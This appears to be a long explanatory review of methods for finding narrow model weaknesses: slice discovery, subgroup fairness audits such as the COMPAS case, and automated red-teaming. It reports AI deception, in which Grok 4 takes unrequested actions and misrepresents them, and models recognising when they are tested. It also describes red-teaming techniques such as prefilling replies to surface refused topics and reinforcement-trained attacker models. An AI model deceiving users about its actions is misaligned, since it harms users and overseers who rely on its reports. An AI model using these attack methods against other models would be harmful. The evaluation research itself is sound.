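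Narrow concepts are even harder to find. The rare slices in these tests made up between 1% and 10% of a class in the training data, and 25 clusters contain 4% of the data each on average. If the ten hospice items from the earlier benchmark fell into an average cluster of 400, the cluster's failure rate would be only 3.25%, which an evaluator would probably overlook. Spotlight, an older method that searches for regions with many errors, has a recommended minimum region size of 2% of the data, so at that setting it cannot isolate a concept that makes up less than 1%.

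The choice of embedding also matters. With trained models and everyday photographs, slice discovery did almost 15 points worse on average when it used the classifier's own internal activity instead of general-purpose embeddings. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, presumably because its activity then represents the cue. Consistent with this, Olesen and colleagues used the classifier's own activity and found that the classifier relied on chest drains and heart-monitor wires. They noticed the wires by comparing X-rays from the best and worst clusters, which can be easier than looking for a theme in the errors alone.

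### What newer methods change

Domino has no direct measure of coherence. Yu and colleagues supply one, manifold compactness, by linking each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and counting how many of those links stay inside the slice. If each item has ten links and on average eight of them lead to other members, the compactness is 8. Their algorithm gives each item i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

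Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the model's loss on item i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. The evaluator chooses a maximum size for the slice.

Yu and colleagues measured what share of the ten highest-ranked items belonged to the true slice on 886 of the public test cases from the Domino project. Their method averaged 47% to 61%, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Their method also scored higher on compactness, but that is weaker evidence because it maximises compactness.

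Domino needs a fixed list of possible answers, whereas this algorithm needs only a number for how bad each result is. Yu and colleagues could therefore apply it to a system that locates pedestrians and traffic lights, where it found slices of night scenes. They also applied it to a toxic-comment classifier, which caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice the algorithm found. Given ten comments from the slice and ten other toxic comments, ChatGPT described the slice as defending marginalised groups, and the researchers agreed after checking. The classifier may have learned to treat praise for minorities as a sign that a comment is harmless. However, the algorithm picked these comments partly because the classifier did badly on them, so 25.2% is not the classifier's success rate on all toxic comments that defend minorities.

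*CB-SLICE* builds its slices from errors alone and recovered known slices more accurately than the methods it was compared with. But it works only on classifiers that first predict named concepts and then base their answer on them, so it can't be used on ordinary chatbots.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Matching a known slice tests the algorithm, but an evaluator also has to interpret the output. Johnson and colleagues tested this step in the study mentioned earlier, with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained an object detector on everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four groups of photographs from Domino, four from a newer method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the detector's misses, for 60 groups in all.

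Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the detector might do badly. The researchers looked for up to 40 photographs matching each description, and for 136 descriptions they found at least 15, enough for the test. They counted a description as correct if the detector's success rate on the matching photographs was more than 20 points below its usual rate for that kind of object.

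| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino helped, but only its advantage over random misses was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because three students described each group and their answers were not independent. PlaneSpot's groups seemed as coherent as Domino's, yet about half of the descriptions were wrong, so a convincing theme is poor evidence of a real weakness.

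The study also provides little evidence about very narrow concepts. Johnson and colleagues left out 44 descriptions for which they could not find 15 matching photographs, and these probably included the rarest subjects.

### The completeness problem

As in the earlier example of snowy stop signs, an algorithm may collect the failures on a subject and leave out the many successes. The group then shows how common the concept is among the errors, but the evaluator needs to know how common errors are among all inputs with that concept. Bayes' rule connects the two:

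P(error | concept) = P(concept | error) × P(error) / P(concept)

On the invented forum, suppose that half of the 1,000 posts mention a knife, since cooks, gardeners and hunters all write about them, and that 22 of the 50 wrongly flagged posts mention one. The failure rate on posts that mention a knife is then 22 out of 500, or 4.4%, slightly below the overall rate of 5%. Someone reading only those 22 posts would naturally suspect that knives confuse the filter, because they wouldn't see how many posts about knives the filter handled correctly.

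The remedy is to collect every available example of the suspected concept, including the model's successes, before calculating the failure rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* calls this semantic slicing and presents a tool for it, SemSlicer. The evaluator enters a concept, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question. A strong language model can label a few examples, and then a smaller, cheaper model answers the question for every item in the dataset. A keyword search would miss too many examples. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and a longer search pattern the researchers wrote by hand found 65%.

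The tool was tested on 26 slices whose members were already known. With perfect sorting, seven of these had significantly worse results than the dataset as a whole. The most accurate fully automatic version identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Sorting 6,000 comments took about 13.5 minutes and cost about $1.70 per concept, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

SemSlicer's sorting was far from perfect, especially for uncommon groups, but some of the apparent mistakes were made by the human annotators. The researchers reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a group and the annotators had not, and decided that 24 did belong.

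Each of the 26 slices made up at least 0.5% of its dataset, and sorting errors distort results more in slices smaller than that. Suppose a tool finds nine of the ten hospice items but also wrongly includes 1% of the other 9,990. The slice then contains about 109 items, only nine of them about hospice care, and its measured failure rate is about 6% instead of 52%. For a concept this small, someone should read the items the tool collected, or the evaluator can write new prompts.

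The evaluator may also have named the wrong concept. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words such as "she". The researcher realised from these texts that the relevant concept was an imbalance of power, and asked for that instead.

Zhang and colleagues' system also reduces manual sorting. It groups errors that probably belong together and has a person confirm selected cases. On several slices of toxic comments, it did well with 2% to 10% of the available labels. Because it sorts only errors, an evaluator still needs the successes to calculate a failure rate.

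*GH-ESD* (2025) makes hypothesis testing part of the search. A language model proposes possible weaknesses of a vision system, a second model finds the relevant parts of the images, and a statistical test checks whether errors follow the proposed pattern. This method doesn't rely on clusters, but it can only find weaknesses that the language model proposes.

### From classifiers to language models

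Clustering may not be the best way to find patterns in a language model's errors, even when the answers are easy to check. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used school mathematics problems and exam questions that already had topic labels. They counted a topic as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They then tested four methods for describing these weaknesses without using the labels, and an AI judge scored how well the descriptions matched the known weaknesses, from 1 to 5.

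The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the failed questions and ask what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 3.9 on the school problems, depending on the model being tested, and 4.5 on mathematics exam questions. IntegrAI, which clusters embeddings, never scored above 3.25.

This is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems. All the mathematics exam topics counted as weaknesses, so listing the topics in the data would have earned a high score. Another clustering method also scored 4.5 there. The scores measured only how well each method recovered the known weaknesses, not how many false ones it added.

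Stringham and colleagues also taught 20 people automatically generated descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting when the model would fail. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. The participants answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

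### What carries over to chatbots

Domino's formula needs a correct label and a fixed list of possible replies, and conversations with a chatbot have neither. An evaluator could replace them with an AI judge's verdict on each reply, or use the judge's score as the loss in Yu and colleagues' algorithm. As with CrowdStrike's code tests, a biased judge could create a slice where the chatbot has no real weakness, so someone should grade a sample of the replies by hand before accepting a slice.

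The evaluator must also decide whether to group the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or descriptions of what went wrong. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines each question with a short description of the error, written by a language model, because embeddings of the questions alone tend to group by subject and its aim is to find out how the model fails. But an evaluator looking for concept-specific failures wants to group by subject. A group such as "the model contradicts itself" may cover dozens of subjects, and nobody can tell from a new prompt whether the prompt belongs in it.

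Huang and colleagues offer a useful answer to part of the completeness problem. To describe a cluster, their system takes a few typical failures and a few from the edge, then pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the model got right. These pairs help the language model that writes the description identify where the failure stops. However, a few pairs can't replace a failure rate, and the system is limited to questions with checkable answers. Its clustering algorithm also sets aside isolated failures as noise, with reported noise rates of 32% to 51%.

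Other studies work with whole conversations. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested language models working together on tasks and had GPT-4o mini describe what went wrong in each failed conversation, without giving it a list of possible faults. The descriptions fell into 16 clusters, with names such as "moved without confirming layout". *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a larger project, ErrorAtlas, that sorted failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, a few of which accounted for most of the errors. Such lists show developers which kinds of mistake are common. But if a chatbot gave evasive answers only about hospice care, those few cases would fall into a general category for evasive answers, which would not show that they were all about hospice care.

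*FailureScope* (2026) compares five models on 363 difficult tasks that can run over several turns, and groups the tasks by the models' behaviour. In one cluster, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the other four failed 85% to 100%. The cluster was so small that the 95% interval for Sonnet's failure rate ran from 40% to 91.5%, so the difference may be due to chance.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, comes closest to what an evaluator needs here. It clusters conversations using only what the users wrote, so the groups cannot depend on the chatbot's replies. Successes and failures end up in the same groups, so an evaluator can calculate a failure rate for each group. The groups in this audit were very broad, though. The GPT-4.1 conversations formed two groups, of 198 and 188 conversations, and one of them consisted of casual chat about hobbies and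 everyday advice. Finding a concept that appears in one in a thousand conversations would take many more conversations and much smaller groups, and with more groups, more of them will look bad by chance.

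## Auditing many subgroups at once

The classifier in the earlier example accepts only black men and white women, yet looks fair when race and gender are checked separately. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can arise unintentionally. In their experiments, standard training methods produced similar disparities on real data.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a comparable dispute in an American court, where five Black women sued General Motors. The evidence showed no discrimination by sex, but the company's seniority system had harmed Black women hired after 1970. The court would not let them sue specifically as Black women, and the judge worried about how many protected classes might follow. The number does grow quickly, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which attributes a group's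 members must have. A subgroup audit tests a model's behaviour on all such groups at once.

### Share times disparity

Kearns and colleagues' audit passes a classifier if every group g in the class satisfies

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. In the gerrymandered example, women as a whole score 0.5 × 0 = 0, but black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A second version compares false positive rates and counts only people whose correct label is negative. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to compare how often it refuses harmless requests from each group.

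Multiplying a group's disparity by its share of the population gives small groups very little protection. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population and has a 50-point disparity scores 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, far below a threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, no group of 1% or less can fail the audit, however badly the model treats it. The hospice defect described earlier has the same share and almost the same disparity, and it moved the benchmark's average by the same 0.0005. For a small group, share times disparity nearly equals the group's effect on the overall rate. The criterion therefore misses small groups for the same reason an average does, although it does catch large disparities that cancel out in an average.

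The share is there for statistical reasons. In a random sample of 10,000 people, a group of 0.1% has about ten members, and an acceptance rate estimated from ten people can easily be off by 30 points. Multiplied by 0.001, that error becomes only 0.0003. One sample can therefore give accurate products for a huge number of groups. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate what share of the population belongs to each group and gets accepted, with 95% confidence that none of the estimates is off by more than 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, m groups require at most

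n = ln(2m / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²)

people. That is about 18,000 for one group and 81,000 for all 262,144. For classes with infinitely many groups, Kearns and colleagues replace the logarithm with a measure of the class's complexity, the VC dimension.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the hospice defect would require a far larger sample. Reducing the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0005 multiplies the sample by 400, to about 32 million people, and the error could still be as large as the hospice score.

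### Why the search is hard

The other difficulty is computing time. A laptop can check 262,144 groups one by one, but 100 attributes would give about 10³⁰. Kearns and colleagues show that searching such a class for an unfair group is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory. The argument is easiest to follow when the classifier accepts half of all people:

1. Treat the classifier's decisions as something to predict from people's attributes alone.
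2. If the classifier accepts every group in the class at the same rate, knowing whether someone belongs to a group doesn't help, and guesses based on membership are right half the time.
3. If it favours one group, guess that it accepts the members and rejects everyone else. These guesses will be right more than half the time. In the gerrymandered example, guessing "accepted" only for black men is right for 75% of people.
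4. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than chance, the people it marks as accepted must have an above-average acceptance rate, so the rule has found an unfair group.

In this case, the accuracy of the guesses is exactly 50% plus twice the group's share times its disparity. For black men, that is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" because the learner only has to beat chance when some rule in the class does. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even for simple classes such as combinations of attributes.

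That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if logistic regression can predict a classifier's decisions on one dataset, it has found an unfair group there. Kearns and colleagues used fast linear regression this way on a dataset about communities and crime. An evaluator could similarly train a small classifier to predict from a prompt whether a chatbot's reply will be bad. If only 2% of replies are bad, always guessing "good" is right 98% of the time, so the evaluator would have to give the bad replies more weight.

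When such a search finds a group, anyone can check the result by counting, but a search that finds nothing does not prove the model fair. Hsu and colleagues stress that linear regression is not guaranteed to find an unfair group. They also studied groups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cut-off. They found that auditing these groups mostly does not get easier when people's attributes follow a bell curve, an assumption that simplifies many learning problems.

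Their proof constructs a classifier that accepts and rejects people in thin alternating stripes along a secret direction, which creates a real disparity for some groups. But an efficient way to tell this classifier from one that decides at random would solve "learning with errors", a problem widely believed to be intractable. If that belief is correct, no efficient audit is guaranteed to determine even whether an unfair group exists. Hsu and colleagues give an efficient method for groups that contain exactly half the population, but it doesn't work for narrow concepts. An accidental defect probably wouldn't form this striped pattern, though someone who wanted to hide a defect might create a similar one.

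### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) audits predicted probabilities instead of decisions. A predictor is calibrated on a group if, among members given a 30% chance of an outcome, about 30% have it, and likewise for every other probability. It is multicalibrated if this holds, within a small error, for every group in a chosen class.

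Calibration on one large group gives its members only weak protection. A lender could give everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the district but too low for the residents most likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if the class of groups it covers includes those residents as a separate group.

Calibration can conflict with equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts match how often it rained in each. Yet on the dry days, the forecast chance of rain was 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second, and the first city's mayor might complain of unfair pessimism. Error rates can differ because an outcome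 is more common in one group, and except in special cases no predictor can both be calibrated and have equal error rates. For chatbots, the counterpart is the problem of harder questions described earlier.

Multicalibration uses a minimum group size instead of multiplying by the group's share, but small groups still require many examples. In the simplest analysis, the number needed grows with the sixth power of one over the minimum size, so halving that size requires 64 times as many. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a better bound. Learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, but the resulting predictor is no less accurate than the one it started from. The method needs numerical predictions, so it is better suited to a filter that estimates how likely a reply is to be harmful than to the chatbot itself.

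### Certifying and flagging groups

An auditor who measures disparities for many groups still has to decide which results to trust. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) distinguishes certifying a group, which means showing that its disparity is within a stated tolerance, from flagging a group, which means showing that its disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. Both tasks require only the model's outputs on examples held back from training, not access to its internal activity.

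Certificates use confidence bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. If each of 58 groups had a separate 95% bound, about three of the bounds would be wrong. Cherian and Candès calculate the margin for the simultaneous bounds with a bootstrap. They resample the data with replacement, recalculate every group's disparity, and record the largest change in any group. They repeat this 500 times and set the margin at the 95th percentile of those largest changes.

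Flags come with a weaker guarantee because a false flag mainly takes up an investigator's time, while a false certificate could leave a harmed group without help. For flags, Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each group gets a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the group's disparity were within the tolerance. For a chosen rate of 10%, the auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of k × 10% / m. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group ranked before it.

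Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and gets these five smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Flagged |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | Flagged |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Flagged |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 | Not flagged |

The third group misses its threshold, but the procedure still flags it because the fourth group meets its threshold. A correction that limited the chance of any false flag to 10% would use a threshold of 0.01 for every group and flag only the first two.

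The thresholds work because even if all m groups were within the tolerance, at most about m × (k × 10% / m) = k × 10% of them, or one-tenth of the k flags, would fall below the k-th threshold by chance. This guarantee holds on average across many audits, so more than a tenth of the flags in any one audit may be wrong. It also doesn't limit how many unfair groups the audit misses.

Cherian and Candès prove that this works in large samples if the groups do not overlap, or if they overlap but each result is either a pass or a fail. They also tested it on models that predict income from Californian census data. In 1,000 trials at each sample size, the false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, against a limit of 10%.

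### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Cherian and Candès audited it with data on 6,781 people that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained in 2016. They tested 58 groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. They flagged a group if its members who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average.

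Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for African-American defendants. The audit traced this to younger African-Americans, but also flagged nearly every other group under 25. The program rated young defendants in general as high-risk too often, which comparing races alone would not have shown.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, had argued that a better measure is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. A high-risk label was therefore at least as accurate for African-American defendants, even though a larger share of those who did not reoffend received one than among white defendants. When the researchers looked for groups at least five points below average on Northpointe's measure, they flagged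 only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

Comparing each group with the overall average can make it hard to tell which attribute matters. Young women may stand out because they are young, because they are women, or because of the combination. Boxer et al. (2026), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, instead compare a subgroup of a protected class with the equivalent subgroup outside it, such as young women with young men. They search for the subgroup with the most significant bias and report that their method detects bias substantially more often than similar audits do.

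### Why small groups get weak bounds

The margin of an ordinary confidence bound shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times smaller gets a margin ten times wider. In Cherian and Candès' basic bootstrap, the margin grows with the square of one over the group's share, so the same reduction in size makes it 10,000 times wider. They therefore offer a rescaled version that restores the ordinary rate for groups above a cut-off, which they set at 1% of the data. Below the cut-off, the margin still grows at the faster rate.

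In the hospice benchmark, a pass-or-fail result with a 2% failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.14. A group with 1% of the 10,000 items has 100 of them, so even a 95% bound for that group alone would have a margin of 1.645 × 0.14 / √100, or 2.3 percentage points. The hospice items have a tenth of that share, so their margin is 100 times wider, or 230 points. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is useless. The auditor can lower the cut-off, but with only ten items the bootstrap is less reliable and no method could give a tight bound.

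With more data, the audit can certify more of the groups that meet the standard. In one of the simulations, the rescaled method certified 15% of these groups when it had 100 examples and 74% when it had 1,600. In the journal version, Cherian and Candès (2024) add that each COMPAS audit took less than a second on a laptop. They also note that confidence bounds realistically require a finite list of groups.

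If the auditor has no such list, they suggest splitting the data in two. The auditor searches one half for promising groups, for instance with a decision tree, and tests only those groups on the other half. Slice discovery could replace the tree. Testing on fresh data prevents the auditor from mistaking a chance cluster of errors for a weakness. However, each half would have only about five hospice items.

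### Empirical likelihood

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests, without the bootstrap, whether a disparity could really be zero. It calculates how far the weights of the data points would have to change to make the disparity exactly zero. A larger change is stronger evidence of a real disparity.

In simulations with a 95% target, the paper's bounds contained the true disparities in 93.7% to 95.5% of runs, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the basic bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 examples, a simplified version completed 2,000 runs in about two seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. But with only 2,000 examples, the simplified version's bounds contained the true disparities in about 91% of runs, a lower share than the bootstrap's. The difference in speed matters little for 58 groups, though it could matter for thousands.

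Tang and colleagues issue much weaker certificates than Cherian and Candès, because they certify a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a significant disparity. A test with very little data rarely finds one, so collecting less evidence makes the certificate easier to get. Cherian and Candès require positive evidence that the disparity is within the tolerance, so a small sample makes certification harder.

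Tang and colleagues also audited COMPAS, with a tolerance of one point instead of five. On Northpointe's measure, they flagged white people over 45 and women under 25, a group Cherian and Candès had also flagged. Their method assumes that no group's share is close to zero, and their proof that it controls false flags covers only groups that do not overlap. These conditions often do not hold for topics, many of which are rare or overlap with others.

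### From people to topics

These audits require a list of attributes and a representative sample. Court records list a defendant's age, sex and race, but a message to a chatbot doesn't come with a list of its topics. An evaluator can use the features of a sparse autoencoder as attributes, or have a language model label each message. 45,000 features form about a billion pairs, so the evaluator would have to limit the combinations or rely on a heuristic search.

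Errors in the labels also carry over into the audit. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* examines this problem on social media, where auditors often have to guess users' demographics. The problem can be worse when the subgroup is a rare topic, because items wrongly labeled as on-topic can outnumber those that are, as in the earlier hospice example.

The second requirement is also hard to meet. Most benchmarks are not random samples of real conversations, so a bound calculated on one may not hold in real use. A company's conversation logs are more representative, but outsiders rarely have access to them, and a certificate based on one month's logs may not hold for the next month's.

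However, topics are easier to sample than groups of people, because an evaluator can always write more questions about hospice care, whereas nobody can add more young women to a set of old court records. If every concept gets the same number of prompts, the evaluator can estimate failure rates equally well for rare and common concepts, and no longer needs to multiply by the share.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works in this setting. Suppose an evaluator tests 45,000 concepts with ten prompts each, and a model without a defect fails 2% of the time. The earlier rule of three failures in ten would produce about 39 false alarms. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the strictest p-value threshold is 0.1 / 45,000, or about 0.0000022. Five failures in ten have a p-value of about 0.0000007, so a concept with five would always be flagged. Four failures have a p-value of about 0.00003, so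 a concept with four would be flagged only if at least 14 concepts had four or more.

The model with the hospice defect would fail at least five of its ten prompts about 67% of the time. With 20 prompts per concept, six failures would be enough, and the model would fail at least six about 99% of the time. These calculations use exact binomial probabilities because Cherian and Candès' p-values rely on a normal approximation, which would be unreliable for so few prompts.

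Such a test would take 900,000 prompts. As in the ten-prompt test, the prompts on each concept would have to cover different situations, or one unlucky answer could count as overwhelming evidence.

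## Searching for unknown topics with generated prompts

When an evaluator tests every concept in a large dictionary, most prompts cover subjects the model handles well. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes prompts for another, and earlier results guide what to try next.

### The basic loop

An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The search then builds on the successful prompts, for example by training the attacker to write more like them. Perez and colleagues developed an influential version of this method in 2022.

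Some researchers still use the simplest form, which has no feedback. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries that might draw out instructions for making a dangerous substance. That version had been trained only to be helpful, so it was less likely to refuse.

### Why the search repeats itself

In reinforcement learning, the attacker earns a reward for each successful prompt. A common objective is to maximise the average of

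R − β × D

where R is the judge's score for the target's reply, D measures how far the attacker's prompts have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the cost of drifting. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this objective, which Perez and colleagues used, tends to produce prompts with little variety.

A calculation shows why. At the optimum, the probability of each prompt is proportional to its original probability times e^(R/β). Suppose the attacker starts by choosing evenly among 1,000 subjects, and the target misbehaves on 60% of prompts about conspiracy theories, 52% of those about hospice care and 2% of the rest. After training, the attacker's prompts would divide as follows:

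| β | Conspiracy theories | Hospice care | The other 998 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 82.6% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost none |

When β is 0.2, the attacker generates much the same prompts as it did before training. When β is 0.01, it generates almost none about hospice care, although the defect there is nearly as severe. Real training can do worse, because it can only reward prompts that the attacker has generated. If the attacker finds conspiracy theories first, its prompts may converge on that topic before it generates any about hospice care.

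*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for staying unpredictable, and novelty rewards, which shrink as similar prompts accumulate. Before anyone tries hospice care, its expected score is 0.02, the same as any other untried subject. The attacker therefore gains by leaving conspiracy theories only if the novelty reward exceeds 0.58, the difference in expected score. If the reward is much larger than that, the attacker scores higher by varying harmless prompts than by finding failures. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), the novelty rewards cover both meaning and wording, and an attacker can vary its wording without reaching a new subject.

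Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split red teaming into two steps. A language model first lists varied attack goals, each with its own scoring rules. The attacker then works on these goals and receives a higher reward for attacks that differ from its past attempts. This keeps the search from concentrating on one easy goal, but it also limits the search to the goals on the list.

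*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much variety an attacker loses when it is rewarded only for success. Over 12 rounds, Tava trained an attacker to beat a small target model while training the target to resist. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava used embeddings to measure the average distance between attacks written for the same request and compared it with the distance before training.

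In all three runs, the attacker ended with 61% to 63% of its original variety, while its success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The loss was gradual to appear, and in two of the runs variety first rose well above its starting level. Tava included no run with a diversity reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss such a reward would prevent. The list of requests was fixed, so the result concerns only variety in methods of attack. An attacker that chooses its own subjects might lose more or less variety.

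### A crawler for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, let the target suggest what to test. Their crawler looks for topics that a model refuses to discuss. It relies on prefilling, in which the auditor supplies the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. This can lead a model to name subjects that it wouldn't list if someone simply asked. The crawler repeats three steps:

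1. It picks a random term from its pool, which at first contains only a generic phrase about sensitive topics. The model, with its reply prefilled, lists related terms, and the crawler keeps the first ten.
2. It drops any term whose embedding is too close to that of a term it already has. The researchers set the cut-off using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
3. It has the model write six requests for help involving each new term, then gives the model those requests without prefilling. If the model refuses at least half the time, the term joins the pool and can lead to further terms.

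The third step needs a separate check because the prefilled words can suggest answers, so a listed term is only a guess. The researchers first tried inserting each term into a simple fixed question. That worked for subjects such as fraud but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as questions about the assistant's personal preferences.

With only six requests per term, the check works best for topics that a model refuses most of the time. If the model refused 30% of requests about a topic, independently each time, the crawler would miss that topic 74% of the time. An embedding cut-off can't remove every duplicate, so another language model groups the refused terms into topics at the end.

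The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B because they needed a model whose forbidden topics they already knew. The developers of this open model published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 83% of them, while asking the model directly what it refuses found 77%. The crawler's total is 31 in the paper's abstract but 30 when the table is added up, and 30 matches both the 83% and the six topics listed as missed in the text. The table's total for direct questioning is 28.

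The crawler therefore found two more topics than direct questions did, a difference that could easily be chance, and direct questions needed fewer prompts. Both methods missed situations such as a user sharing a dream or a challenge, which are more kinds of conversation than subjects. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so the test can't show how many of the crawler's other topics were mistakes.

The crawler did much better on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model further trained to reason in DeepSeek's style. It found refusals that direct questions had not revealed, on Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. In nearly all refusals, the model's visible reasoning was empty. Empty reasoning was a useful clue but weak evidence on its own, because it also came before many short, harmless answers. When the researchers forced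 the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

The most important result concerns R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity fine-tuned to remove censorship. Perplexity had tested it on a fixed benchmark and declared it free of political censorship. Rager and colleagues crawled a quantized (compressed) copy and found that it refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the unquantized version refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unquantized version during development but was serving customers the quantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

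This shows that a model can pass a test while customers get a version that would fail it. It is weaker evidence that crawling beats a fixed benchmark, because one of the refused questions was about Tiananmen Square in 1989, an obvious item for any benchmark of Chinese censorship. Perplexity might have caught the problem by running its existing test on the quantized model.

The crawler searches a narrower range of topics than its open-ended design suggests, because it starts from the idea of a sensitive topic and follows the model's associations. A model that gives evasive answers about hospice care may never list the subject as sensitive. Even if it did, the third step checks only for refusals, so the crawler would miss bad advice or insecure code.

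### Petri and Bloom

Automated auditors hold whole conversations with the target. One of the best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the situation an auditor model should create. One built-in seed tests whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode.

The auditor plays the user, writes the target's system prompt and simulates any tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript and cites the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns. Prefilling is off by default because many leading models no longer allow it, which also limits the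 models on which Rager and colleagues' crawler can work.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that no AI developer controls it. Version 3 separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each one. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the target's real standing instructions and surrounding software, because models can often identify a test from its artificial details. Anthropic says that it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The latest release in Meridian Labs' change log is 3.0.9.

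Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which did best overall. Two auditors ran each of 181 seeds once per model, and three judges scored every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it. Anthropic also rewrote seeds and added a filter for unrealistic messages from the auditor. Together these changes cut, by a median of 47.3%, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. But the opportunities to misbehave also became less obvious, and some targets overlooked them.

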